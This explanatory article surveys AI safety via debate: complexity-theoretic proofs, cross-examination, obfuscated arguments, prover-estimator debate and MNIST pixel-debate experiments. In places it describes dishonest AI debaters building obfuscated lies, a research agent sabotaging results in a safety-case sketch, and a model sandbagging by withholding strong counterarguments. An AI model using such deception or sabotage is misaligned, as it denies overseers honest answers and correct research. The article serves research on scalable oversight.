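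Barnes and colleagues work through an example with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes one memory cell at a time. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and Bob claims a false final state. Alice can still manage the first round because she knows what the halfway state should be, and that any state leading to Bob's final state must differ from the correct one in at least one cell. She asks Bob what is in that cell and uses his answer to choose which half to attack.

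Later in the debate, the disputed stretch runs from one vaguely described state, X, through another, Y, to a third, Z. There may be exponentially many readings of Y that follow from some reading of X, and exponentially many that lead to some reading of Z, but none that do both. If Alice attacks the stretch from X to Y, Bob adopts a reading of Y that follows from X. If she attacks the stretch from Y to Z, he adopts one that leads to Z. Alice can no longer force him to commit to one reading by asking about individual cells, because a polynomial number of answers still leaves exponentially many readings. Bob also doesn't break the rule about sharing a snapshot, since both halves share the same description of Y.

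### Copies that answer from one table

Cross-examination fixes this because a copy of Bob saved at the start of the debate doesn't know which half Alice will attack. If she asks it what is in cell 7 after step 1,000, its answer can't depend on anything that happened after it was saved. The same is true for every other cell and step, so the answers Bob's copies would give form a table with a row for each step and a column for each cell. The table is exponentially large and nobody writes it down, but it constrains Bob as if he had published it before the debate began.

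If his copies answer at random, then by convention each cell of the table holds an answer that they give with probability at least one half. Such an answer always exists because the only options are 0 and 1.

Bob's table must start from the correct initial state and end in his false final state, or Alice can attack the first or last row directly. So at some point a row doesn't follow from the row before it. One step of a Turing machine depends on only a few cells, so the mistake involves only a few cells. Alice narrows the debate to that step, and Bob has to say what those cells contain. If he gives the values in the table, the judge sees a wrong step. If he changes one, Alice asks ten copies of Bob the same question. The chance that none of them gives the value in the table is less than one in a thousand, so the judge almost certainly sees a contradiction.

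Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP because the table can contain an exponentially long proof that a debater has found, as well as a record of steps a machine was bound to take. When the right answer is "yes", an honest debater with unlimited ability can find a valid proof and have its copies answer from it. No valid proof exists when the right answer is "no", so every table a liar could use has a flaw.

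Babai, Fortnow and Lund had already shown in 1990 that a verifier can check any claim in NEXP by questioning several provers who can't communicate, much as detectives interview suspects in separate rooms. Those provers are all on the same side and may all be lying, so the verifier has to find the flaw without help. A random check of an exponentially large table would almost certainly miss one bad entry. The 1990 proof solves this by having the provers answer from an algebraically encoded table, in which one error spreads to many entries. Debate doesn't need this encoding because Alice knows where the error is and wants to reveal it.

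Doing without the algebra is an advantage if some steps depend on human judgment. The algebra needs an explicit formula for what counts as a correct step, and nobody has one for whether a contract clause is fair, so one can only ask a person. A single prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that this famous theorem becomes false when computations may consult a black box. Protocols with competing debaters still work in that setting.

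### Checking one location

The same paper gives a much simpler protocol for computations short enough to write out in full. One debater writes out the computation and the other critiques it.

1. The author writes out the result of every step.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and redoes the step. The author wins if the step is right, and the critic wins if it is wrong.

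An honest author wins no matter which step the critic challenges. If the author's final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest critic can find it by running the computation.

The theorem covers any problem that a program can decide in T steps, where the program may ask a human questions of length l. It models human judgment as an "oracle" that answers any question without revealing how, as Li and colleagues also do, and the aim is to consult the oracle as rarely as possible. In the resource requirements below, O(x) means at most a constant multiple of x. Log T is the number of bits needed to name one of T steps, which is about 20 for a million steps.

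- Each honest debater needs O(T log T) time, little more than it takes to run the computation once.
- The judge needs O(l log T) time, enough to look up the relevant entries and redo one step.
- The judge consults human judgment O(1) times, a number that doesn't grow with the computation. In this protocol it is at most once.

The halving protocol is harder on the judge, who needs O(S log T) time, where S is the amount of memory the program uses. With a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, the judge has to read about 20 snapshots, or 200,000 bits. If the disputed step depends on 100 entries, each with a 20-bit address, checking that location takes about 2,000 bits. (Both figures ignore the constants.)

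In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how few bits a judge needs to read. They represent the computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The author writes down the output of every gate, and the critic gives the number of a faulty gate. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log s bits for the gate's number and three more for its output and two inputs. The author loses if the output doesn't match the inputs, for example if an AND gate has inputs 1 and 0 but a claimed output of 1.

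They then apply this method to the judge. After an ordinary debate, one debater writes out the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and the other points to a mistake in it. Any problem that debate can decide efficiently therefore requires the judge to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question. No method could do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach at most 2ᵏ positions, so if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, k must be at least log n.

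The bound given by Brown-Cohen and colleagues depends on the size of the judge's circuit. A circuit of a million gates needs about 23 readings, and one of 10¹⁸ gates needs about 63. Their conclusion that a million-bit question takes only around 20 readings, however complex the problem, therefore seems too generous, though even 63 is very few. The bigger obstacle is that both debaters must know the judge's circuit, and nobody can write out a person's reasoning gate by gate. The paper lists judges with opaque workings, including language models, among its open problems.

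### What the proofs assume

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. Finding which half of a prime count is false, or finding a flaw in an exponentially large table, takes computing power that no real debater has. The NEXP proof also requires equally capable debaters, because Alice has to know how Bob's copies will answer. Checking one location requires less of the debaters, since an honest one only has to run the computation, but someone must first break the problem into steps that a person could check.

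These proofs treat human judgment as correct by definition, so they can't show that debate corrects a mistake that people reliably make. A dishonest critic could even seek out such mistakes. Suppose a computation has a million steps and people would misjudge one in every 10,000. An honest author would lose at any of those 100 steps, and the critic has to name only one. Slides presenting *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* list this kind of bias as a problem for future work.

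The paper allows for random disagreement. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and an AI system must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. People won't agree on every study, so the author states the probability that a person would see a clear flaw in a given study, such as 3/4. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the author wins if the fraction who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. If the critic doesn't object, each debater supplies a random number through a copy of itself, and the protocol combines the two numbers to draw the outcome so that neither debater can rig it.

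The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, provided the final answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in the judgments. A constant K measures this sensitivity. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the computation.

The number of human judgments is constant, but it can still be very large. With the constants printed in the protocol and K equal to 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human ratings. Theorists often choose such constants to make a proof easy to write, so this figure is not an estimate of what a practical version would need.

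### A game with no stable strategy

The rock-paper-scissors game between teams of copies shows why Barnes and colleagues suspected that cross-examination leaves debate without an equilibrium. Assuming that the game is a draw if both teams fail to match, any strategy a team chooses has a reply that beats it on average. A team that always plays the same move is easy to beat, and a team whose members choose at random will lose more often than it wins against some fixed move. For example, two players who choose each move equally often match only a third of the time, so a team that always plays rock wins 7/9 of its games against them and loses 1/9.

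This result treats each team as one player. If each of the four players could change only its own moves, choosing at random would be an equilibrium, because no player can improve its chance of matching a partner who picks at random. But copies of a model share the same weights, so training changes them all together.

The NEXP proof doesn't rule out the same instability. Alice can't question copies about exponentially many entries, so she has to choose her attack by predicting their answers. The proof shows that every dishonest strategy loses to an honest opponent who knows it, which is weaker than showing that one honest strategy beats them all. In rock-paper-scissors, too, every move loses to an opponent who knows it. Training might therefore keep moving Bob from one table of lies to another as Alice learns to beat each one.

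The protocol with a written-out computation avoids this. An honest author can write the same thing whoever the critic is, and an honest critic reads the computation before making any accusation. Since honesty wins against every opponent, neither side has to predict the other. This removes the equilibrium worry for computations short enough to write out, but not for the exponentially large tables that extend debate's power to NEXP.

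### Questioning a single model

Most people who use a language model have nobody to argue against it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give conditions under which a person can still decide whether to accept the model's claim. In their example, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims the schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

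The claim and the records must stay fixed, and a revised answer starts a new review. The guarantees then need three numbers:

- q, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. With one random requirement out of 100, q is 0.99.
- c, a lower limit on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a, a lower limit on the chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

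The chance that a false claim passes a round is at most 1 − c(1 − q). The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this limit after every pass. The organiser accepts the claim if the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out first. Zhang and colleagues prove that this risk stays below δ however the model adapts its answers. If the limit on rounds is high enough, the organiser accepts a true claim from an honest model with a probability of at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed.

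These conditions suit some tasks far better than others. To check a product of two large matrices, the organiser can multiply both sides by a random vector, which has at least an even chance of revealing any error. If the person and the model are as reliable as assumed, five such checks keep the risk of accepting a false product below 5%, and a true one passes at least 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues have not yet measured that reliability with human reviewers.

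With 100 scheduling requirements, a c of 0.9 and the same 5% limit, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Even if the model always answers perfectly, the chance that all 332 checks are done correctly could be as low as 0.9³³², which is practically zero. There may be only one conflict among the 100 requirements, and the organiser has to find it by luck. If a speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, an opponent who had noticed the clash could name the two sessions, and the organiser would have only one comparison to make.

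## Consistent arguments too long for either debater to check

An opponent who knows only that the conference schedule must contain a conflict somewhere has nothing to show the judge. A liar can exploit this without dodging a question, shifting the meaning of a word or contradicting himself, so he can obey every consistency rule and still win. Barnes and Christiano described the tactic in *Debate update* in December 2020, after dishonest debaters had used it in human debates about physics problems.

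In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. Only a few are faulty, and there are too many steps to search. The honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

### Splitting a false claim

Barnes and Christiano show how Bob can use formal logic to defend a false claim, F. He picks any proposition A that both debaters consider 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Logicians count "A implies F" as false only when A is true and F is false. Because F is false, the implication is false exactly when A is true, so one of Bob's two claims is always false and the other is true. Alice has an even chance of picking the false one.

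If she challenges A, Bob picks another 50% proposition, B. He now claims that B implies A, and that "B implies A" implies A. When A is true, both of these are true. When A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. He can split "A implies F" in the same way with a third proposition, C. That makes four claims, of which one is false:

| The facts | Bob's one false claim |
|---|---|
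| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | "B implies A" implies A |
| A true, C true | C implies "A implies F" |
| A true, C false | "C implies 'A implies F'" implies "A implies F" |

Each row has a probability of one in four. Every further split doubles the number of claims and still leaves only one false, so after ten splits only one of the 1,024 claims is false. Bob doesn't have to write them all down, because the debate follows one path and he needs only one new proposition per round. If Alice guesses at each split, she reaches the false claim in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge finds that Bob's last claim is true.

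Bob looks for a subclaim that sounds relevant, is probably true if his answer is right, and is about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. After doing this many times, he is either defending something true or has collected enough convenient false assumptions to make F easy to defend.

The judge shouldn't reject every long argument whose conclusion the opponent disputes, because Alice may need a long argument too. Suppose she defends a true claim with 1,024 sound steps. Bob can say what she said about his argument, that there is a mistake somewhere and he can't tell where. If the judge starts out thinking that a sound argument and one with a single faulty step are equally likely, the probability that Alice's argument is sound is 50%. Checking 100 steps and finding no mistake should raise it to only about 53%, and checking 512 should raise it to only 67%.

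### A number that nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two prime factors that nobody has published. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice runs one, reports that RSA-2048 isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Bob says the number is prime. He picks a number X, of a size that makes the two possibilities look about equally likely, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Alice knows that at least one of these claims is wrong, but if she could reliably tell which, she could factor the number.

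Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. Alice could explain to the judge that checking her proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If her proof had a mistake, Bob should have found it by now, whereas her failure to find a factor means very little. Judges could learn to distrust arguments like Bob's. The example shows that the problem is possible but is poor evidence that it is common.

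The two researchers thought that other obfuscated arguments would be harder to recognise, and pointed out that mathematicians have accepted some incorrect proofs for years. They looked for signs that would identify a dishonest argument. One possible sign was that the argument differed from how the debater actually reached its belief, but an honest debater may also have to replace an intuition with steps that a layperson can follow. The dishonest arguments were also long and depended on every step, but honest arguments can have the same features.

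A commenter suggested that Alice should start a debate about whether Bob's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to justify that feeling to the judge.

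### Why consistency rules don't catch it

A liar with an obfuscated argument can commit to its details without hurting his case. Cross-examination was supposed to make that a bad option, along with contradicting himself and refusing to answer. Bob can fix A, B, C and every later proposition before the debate begins. His copies will all give the same answers because he has no reason to change them. If Alice asks a copy which of the 1,024 claims is false, it can truthfully reply that it doesn't know.

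The other rules don't help either, because Bob never takes anything back and each pair of claims does imply the claim it supports. Cross-examination worked in the NEXP proof because Alice had unlimited ability and knew which row of Bob's table was faulty, but here she doesn't know which claim is false.

Barnes and Christiano also let debaters state probabilities. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and the judge just picks the better answer, a liar who says 99.99% will beat an honest debater who says 98% in 98% of debates. Barnes and Christiano therefore changed the scoring to measure how accurate each debater's probabilities were, which deals with overconfidence. But Bob can also say that each of his 1,024 claims has a small chance of being false, and then he and Alice no longer disagree about any claim the judge could check.

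### What debaters with limited ability can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what lies in a complexity class called MA. The class is named for Merlin, a prover with unlimited computing power, and Arthur, a judge who runs a randomised polynomial-time program. Merlin sends Arthur one proof of polynomial length. If the correct answer is "yes", Arthur accepts some proof with probability at least 2/3, and if it is "no", he accepts any given proof with probability at most 1/3. He can make both kinds of error as rare as he likes by repeating the check.

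MA is roughly NP with coin tosses, and it lies inside PSPACE. It has a single prover and no opposing debater. Researchers had hoped that debate would let a judge trust exponentially large arguments after seeing one path through them, but MA allows only arguments short enough to write out and check.

One commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and then quote each other's. Barnes replied that this works and was close to how she expected to run debates in practice, but that it has the same limit. If the debaters can check that many steps, they could also write out both proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human look for errors, without a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* accepts this limit by having one debater write out the whole computation. For a large software change, the author would have to document how and why every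 part works and answer every plausible objection in advance.

The class MA is an analogy here, as PSPACE and NEXP were, and there is no theorem on how often a real model will run into the limit. Barnes and Christiano expected this limit to matter a great deal. Human experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle in a reasonable time with an argument that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could still trust two kinds of long argument: those small enough for a random search to find any flaw, and those robust enough to be wrong only if many of their steps are wrong.

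### Making the liar find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, builds on the idea of robust arguments. One debater, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. With Bob as a dishonest prover and Alice as an honest estimator, the debate goes like this:

1. Bob says whether the original claim is true, and Alice gives the probability that it is. Bob receives a small opening reward if his answer matches a random outcome drawn with Alice's probability.
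2. Bob splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Alice gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and therefore for each subclaim.
4. Bob picks a subclaim and says whether Alice's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. Bob splits that subclaim and Alice gives probabilities for the parts, which imply a new probability for the subclaim. If it has moved in the direction Bob named, he gains in proportion to the change. If it has moved the other way, he loses in proportion.
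6. They continue until they reach a subclaim that a human can judge. The verdict counts as 1 for true and 0 for false, and Bob gains or loses according to how far Alice's last probability was from it.

Alice loses whatever Bob gains. Bob now chooses where the debate goes and has to find an error in Alice's probabilities, whereas under the earlier rules Alice chose and had to find the false claim.

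In the argument for F, Alice knows that F is false and gives it a probability of 0. Either A or "A implies F" must be false, so she gives each of them 1/2 and says that they are never both true. Bob picks A and says that 1/2 is too low. When he splits A, Alice gives each part a probability of 3/4 and gives 1/2 to both being true. That matches the 1/2 she gave A, so Bob gains nothing.

| Number of splits | Alice's probability that the disputed claim is true |
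|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 7/8 |
| 10 | 1,023/1,024 |

Suppose Bob says that the last probability is too low as well. The human judge will find the claim true 1,023 times out of 1,024, and each time Bob gains 1/1,024 of a point. The other time he loses 1,023/1,024 of a point, so his gains and losses cancel exactly. He has also lost the opening reward, because Alice gave F no chance of being true. Alice has beaten the obfuscated argument without learning which claim was false.

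Bob can profit only if he knows something about the subclaims that Alice's probabilities don't reflect. The paper proves that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. But the bound on the extra computation grows at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a split, so the proof is useful only if each claim is split into a few subclaims.

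The proof also shows that a good estimator exists without showing how to build one. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and adjusts them wherever the prover could tell them from the truth, but those adjustments require the correct answers. Training would therefore have to find the estimator. Since the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

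In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes wrote that the technical work impressed her but that she found the paper's title a bit misleading. She did not think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Her caution seems justified, because the protocol makes new demands on honest provers.

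### Stable arguments

Now suppose Alice is the prover and Bob, the estimator, uses an obfuscated argument as a criticism. Alice defends a true claim with 100 true subclaims, all necessary. Bob says the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and he gives each a 99% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent with each other. Alice picks a subclaim and says 99% is too low. The judge agrees, but she gains only 0.01 points, even though Bob was completely wrong about the main claim.

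To prevent this, the paper requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. Alice's 100 necessary subclaims have a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to certain failure. A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies can be much more stable. If 66 out of 99 studies find that a drug works, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong before the majority changes. To claim that the drug doesn't work, Bob would have to give those 66 studies an average chance of about 26% of being wrong, so ρ is about 4.

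The amount at stake grows by a factor of ρ each round, from the opening reward to the human judgment, which is worth up to one point. With ρ set to 4 and one split, the opening reward is 1/16 of a point, or about 0.06. When Alice defends the 100 necessary subclaims, Bob's lie deprives her of 0.06 points and he loses only 0.01, so he benefits from lying. In the drug example, lying loses him about 0.26 points if Alice picks the subclaim he underrates most. The paper proves that if an honest prover's argument is stable and she can answer all of its subclaims, no estimator can do better than tell the truth.

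According to the paper, stability is required for usefulness but not for safety, because only the guarantee for honest provers depends on stability. If Alice knows a true answer but has only an unstable argument for it, Bob may beat her and the answer goes unrewarded. A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the estimator can still hold down his average reward.

This distinction has an exception. The paper suggests stabilising a weak argument by taking a vote among several pieces of evidence for each subclaim, which works only if the pieces are independent. Ten studies based on the same faulty data could all be wrong, and the vote would then make a false claim look stable. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so in this case a failure affects safety too.

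It is also unclear how many arguments are both stable and small enough. One bad line can make a mathematical proof fail, so the paper suggests that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and keep the new protocol for claims that rest on noisy evidence. But those claims tend to need many pieces of evidence. The eightfold growth gives a factor of about 134 million for a split into 9 studies, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 studies. These factors come from a proof and are not forecasts, but they don't support using the drug example as it stands.

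### Picking a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob splits his claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Alice shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Bob loses at once. Otherwise she picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there. She only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, so that she can work out how often to pick each one. She doesn't have to give probabilities or have any idea where the error is.

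In the drug example, if Bob is lying about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 studies he counts must be wrong, so Alice picks a wrong one at least a quarter of the time. If the argument has five equally stable levels, her chance of following the error through all five is at least one in 1,024 in each debate. About 3,070 debates would give her a 95% chance of catching him at least once. If Bob relied on 50 studies out of 99 at each level, her chance in each debate could be as low as one in 312 million.

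This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for every question rather than only on average, and each debater's honest strategy is best whatever the other does. That should make training more stable, since Alice no longer has to adapt to each new kind of lie.

Li and colleagues also prove that no checker can do much better under the same assumptions. If a tree of claims is d levels deep and has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every split, a checker who wants the right answer with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments. Bob's argument for F is 10 levels deep and has two necessary claims at each split, so d is 10 and ρ is 2. To be right 95% of the time, the checker needs at least 922 judgments, nearly as many as it would take to judge all 1,024 final claims.

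Prover-estimator debate has this problem too. With the same ρ and d, an honest prover can count on a reward of only 1/2,048 of a point. The paper estimates that training needs a number of debates proportional to ρᵈ, which is 1,024 here, before it gets a useful signal. Alice's probabilities kept Bob from gaining by his lie, but the reward for honesty is so small that it would take many debates to notice the difference.

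The lower bound assumes that the only way to learn how a human would judge a claim is to ask. A debater that could predict human judgments well might do better, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit the fact that both debaters can solve the same problems. They also describe 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi that removes the opponent. In one of their results, a single prover is enough if the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the human answers, so the argument must again be robust.

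### Reading little and finding nothing

These numbers look very different from those in *Debate is efficient with your time*, where a judge needed to read about 23 bits to check a computation with a million gates. The paper defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In Bob's tree, ten bits are enough to name any of the 1,024 claims, so a judge could settle the debate by reading ten bits and checking one claim, provided somebody knows which claim to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters and list the case of limited debaters as an open problem.

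Their other results concern the judge and rest on the same assumption. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still needs at least log n − 3 readings if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, so random choice saves almost no readings. Proving that some ordinary problem needs many more readings would be very hard. Showing that a problem in NP needs log n + 6 would prove that any circuit for it has at least 8n gates, while the best bound anyone has proved for such a problem is about 5n.

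### A safety case that relies on the protocol

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a possible safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research with false results. The agent would work in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps spending 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks. It would send back something like a research paper, and the company would then reset the data centre.

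The case rests on four claims: training has brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game, an agent that plays this way is wrong in only a small fraction of cases, continued training during use keeps the error rate low, and the setting is safe enough for the remaining errors to be tolerable. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, although they expect the case's structure to work with other protocols.

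The protocol matters most for the claim about errors. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that develops every argument and counterargument and has a human judge every branch. This process would expose an obfuscated argument because it checks every step, but it would take far too much work to run. They need a proof that debate gives the same answers as this process, apart from small disturbances, and they hope that prover-estimator debate can supply it. They also need evidence for the stability condition, which is that small disturbances don't change the conclusion. They had no such evidence and left that box in their diagram empty.

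A model might also avoid trying a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. People may make the same mistakes repeatedly, and these won't average out as random ones do. The researchers say that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety from their sketch.

Another gap is equivocation. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination guards against it and prover-estimator debate does not, and they hope a future protocol will combine the two. Even the imaginary process that checks every branch might miss a change of meaning, because people answer questions about each branch separately. The published protocol borrows one element of cross-examination by having the prover answer questions in the last round without seeing the rest of the debate. This keeps the underlying evidence fixed, but not the meanings of the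 words in the subclaims, so Bob could still use both senses of "between 5 and 10".

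## A controlled test of commitment with image pixels

It is hard to measure how much a debater gains by shifting the meaning of a word, because somebody has to decide when the meaning has changed. Switching from one false answer to another is easier to study, and Irving and colleagues did so in 2018 with a game without words. Two programs showed a judge a few pixels of a handwritten digit. In one version, the lying program had to name its false digit before the first pixel was shown. In the other, it never had to name one.

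### The pixel game

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Both players see the whole image. One argues for the true digit, and the other tries to make the judge get it wrong. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen 4 or 6. They can only reveal genuine pixels from the digit's strokes.

The judge is a small neural network that sees only the revealed pixels. The researchers trained it beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. It recognises 59.4% of digits from 6 random pixels and 48.2% from 4. Irving and colleagues thought that training the judge together with the players would make a particularly bad test of debate, because such training requires knowing the right answers and debate is supposed to work without them.

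*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) constructs a dataset on which a judge who receives features from two opposing players can cooperate perfectly with one of them, even though the features are uninformative. The judge's high accuracy would then not show that the players had given it good evidence. A judge that is trained on random pixels and then kept fixed can't develop this kind of cooperation.

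The players don't learn either. Before each move, a search program tries 10,000 continuations, checks how the judge would score them, and plays the move it has explored most. Both sides therefore play close to the best possible game against this judge. The results show how good the best strategies are, but not whether training would find them.

Without precommitment, the judge picks the most likely of all ten digits, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. With precommitment, both players name a digit at the start and the judge chooses only between those two. The liar still gets its best choice of lie, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of the nine lies succeeded.

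The table shows how often the honest player won.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Liar may adapt | Lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | **Average** | **74.4%** | **88.9%** |
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | **Average** | **59.7%** | **85.2%** |

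Precommitment, which stops the liar from changing its lie, cuts the liar's success rate from 25.6% to 11.1% with 6 pixels and from 40.3% to 14.8% with 4. The rule removes more than half of the liar's wins in both cases. With 4 pixels, it helps the honest player more than two extra pixels would, since those would only reduce the liar's success rate to 25.6%.

The search involves some chance, so taking the best of nine games favours the liar a little. Irving and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player wins 87.7% of games with 6 pixels and 83.8% with 4, so the adjustment accounts for very little of the gain.

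### Why a fixed lie is weaker

Without precommitment, the honest player needs a single set of pixels on which the true digit outscores all nine others, but with precommitment it can use a different set against each lie. In a sample game that Irving and colleagues published, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would share. The honest player replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no stroke. This works well against a 6, but without precommitment the liar could switch to another digit that has a stroke there.

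Precommitment therefore stops the liar from adapting its lie to the pixels already revealed, and it lets the honest player know which digit to argue against. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Having the liar fix its digit in secret could separate them, because the liar couldn't switch but the honest player would still have to guess the digit.

Precommitment helps the honest player more when the liar has the last move. Without precommitment, a liar who moves last can wait until every other pixel is visible before deciding which digit to suggest. In the 6-pixel game, precommitment raises the honest player's win rate by 20.0 percentage points when the liar moves last and by 8.9 points when the honest player does. In the 4-pixel game, the gains are 32.8 and 18.3 points. This suggests that a good part of the liar's advantage came from adapting late, but the liar's final move can't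 be the whole explanation, because the honest player gains a fair amount even when it moves last.

Precommitment might provide much less of either benefit in a verbal debate. A liar that names the digit 6 makes a claim with only one meaning. But if Bob commits to the sentence "the passport will be ready in time", he can still choose between two meanings of "ready" later, and Alice doesn't know which one to attack. The MNIST figures measure how much commitment helps when the claim is perfectly definite, and the gain is likely to be smaller when it isn't.

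### The lies that still worked

Most successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no such pattern, so the players were exploiting something about the game.

Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the ban on revealing black pixels. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest player would want to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have a white stroke. But the rules let it reveal only white pixels, and many of those in a 5 would also fit an 8.

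No consistency rule would help against a liar that says "8" at the start and sticks to it, because that liar is consistent. Both players can see the detail in the image that would refute the lie, but the honest player isn't allowed to show it to the judge. Some of the liar's remaining 11.1% may therefore come from this restriction on evidence, which different rules could remove.

### Comparing debate with a single adviser

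The 2018 experiment compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* adds a comparison with consultancy, in which one adviser picks both the answer and all the evidence. The judge sees 4 of an image's 36 square cells. Neither the debaters nor the adviser are required to lie. The first debater names whichever digit it expects to score best with the judge, and the main measure is how often that digit is correct.

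The first debater named the right digit for 95.3% of MNIST images when the judge was trained on random cells and then frozen, as in 2018. A consultant did so for 90.4%, and the judge alone did so for 60.6% after seeing four random cells. Across six sets of images, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more accurate than consultancy when all players chose their moves perfectly.

That result is weaker support for debate than it looks, because a much simpler method does almost as well. Averaging the judge's opinion over all 58,905 possible choices of four cells and taking the digit with the highest average gives 93.5% on MNIST without any debate. On the six sets, debate with perfect players scored between 4.0 points below this average and 1.8 points above it. The opponent seems to have been useful mainly because it stopped the first debater from finding rare combinations of cells that fool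 the judge.

A handful of random pixels is a weak baseline, so the 2018 jump from 59.4% to 88.9% shouldn't be read as the value of having an opponent. The comparison between a fixed and a changing lie is more reliable because both versions used the same judge and search method.

The extension also trained judges on the kind of game they would judge, and debate then lost its lead. When the judge was told which digits the players had named, the first debater was right on at most 94.1% of MNIST images, and a consultant on 94.4%.

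### When both debaters may give the same answer

Those trained judges also provide some evidence about when a debater should have to commit to a digit. The first debater always names its digit before any cells appear. The second debater either names no digit and only attacks the first debater's, names one before any cells appear, or names one after all of them have appeared. The table gives the MNIST results for games in which the first debater reveals two cells and the second then reveals two more.

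| When the second debater names a digit | Judge right, digits hidden from it | First debater right, digits hidden from judge | Judge right, digits shown to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Before the cells appear | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| After the cells appear | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |

The 58.4% is close to what a judge gets from random cells. If the first debater's digit would beat any rival, the second debater does best to name the same digit. They then tie whatever the cells show, so neither has a reason to reveal informative ones. Making the second debater wait until the end to name its digit prevents it from securing a tie in advance. The first debater then has to reveal cells that support its digit, while the second tries to make another digit look better.

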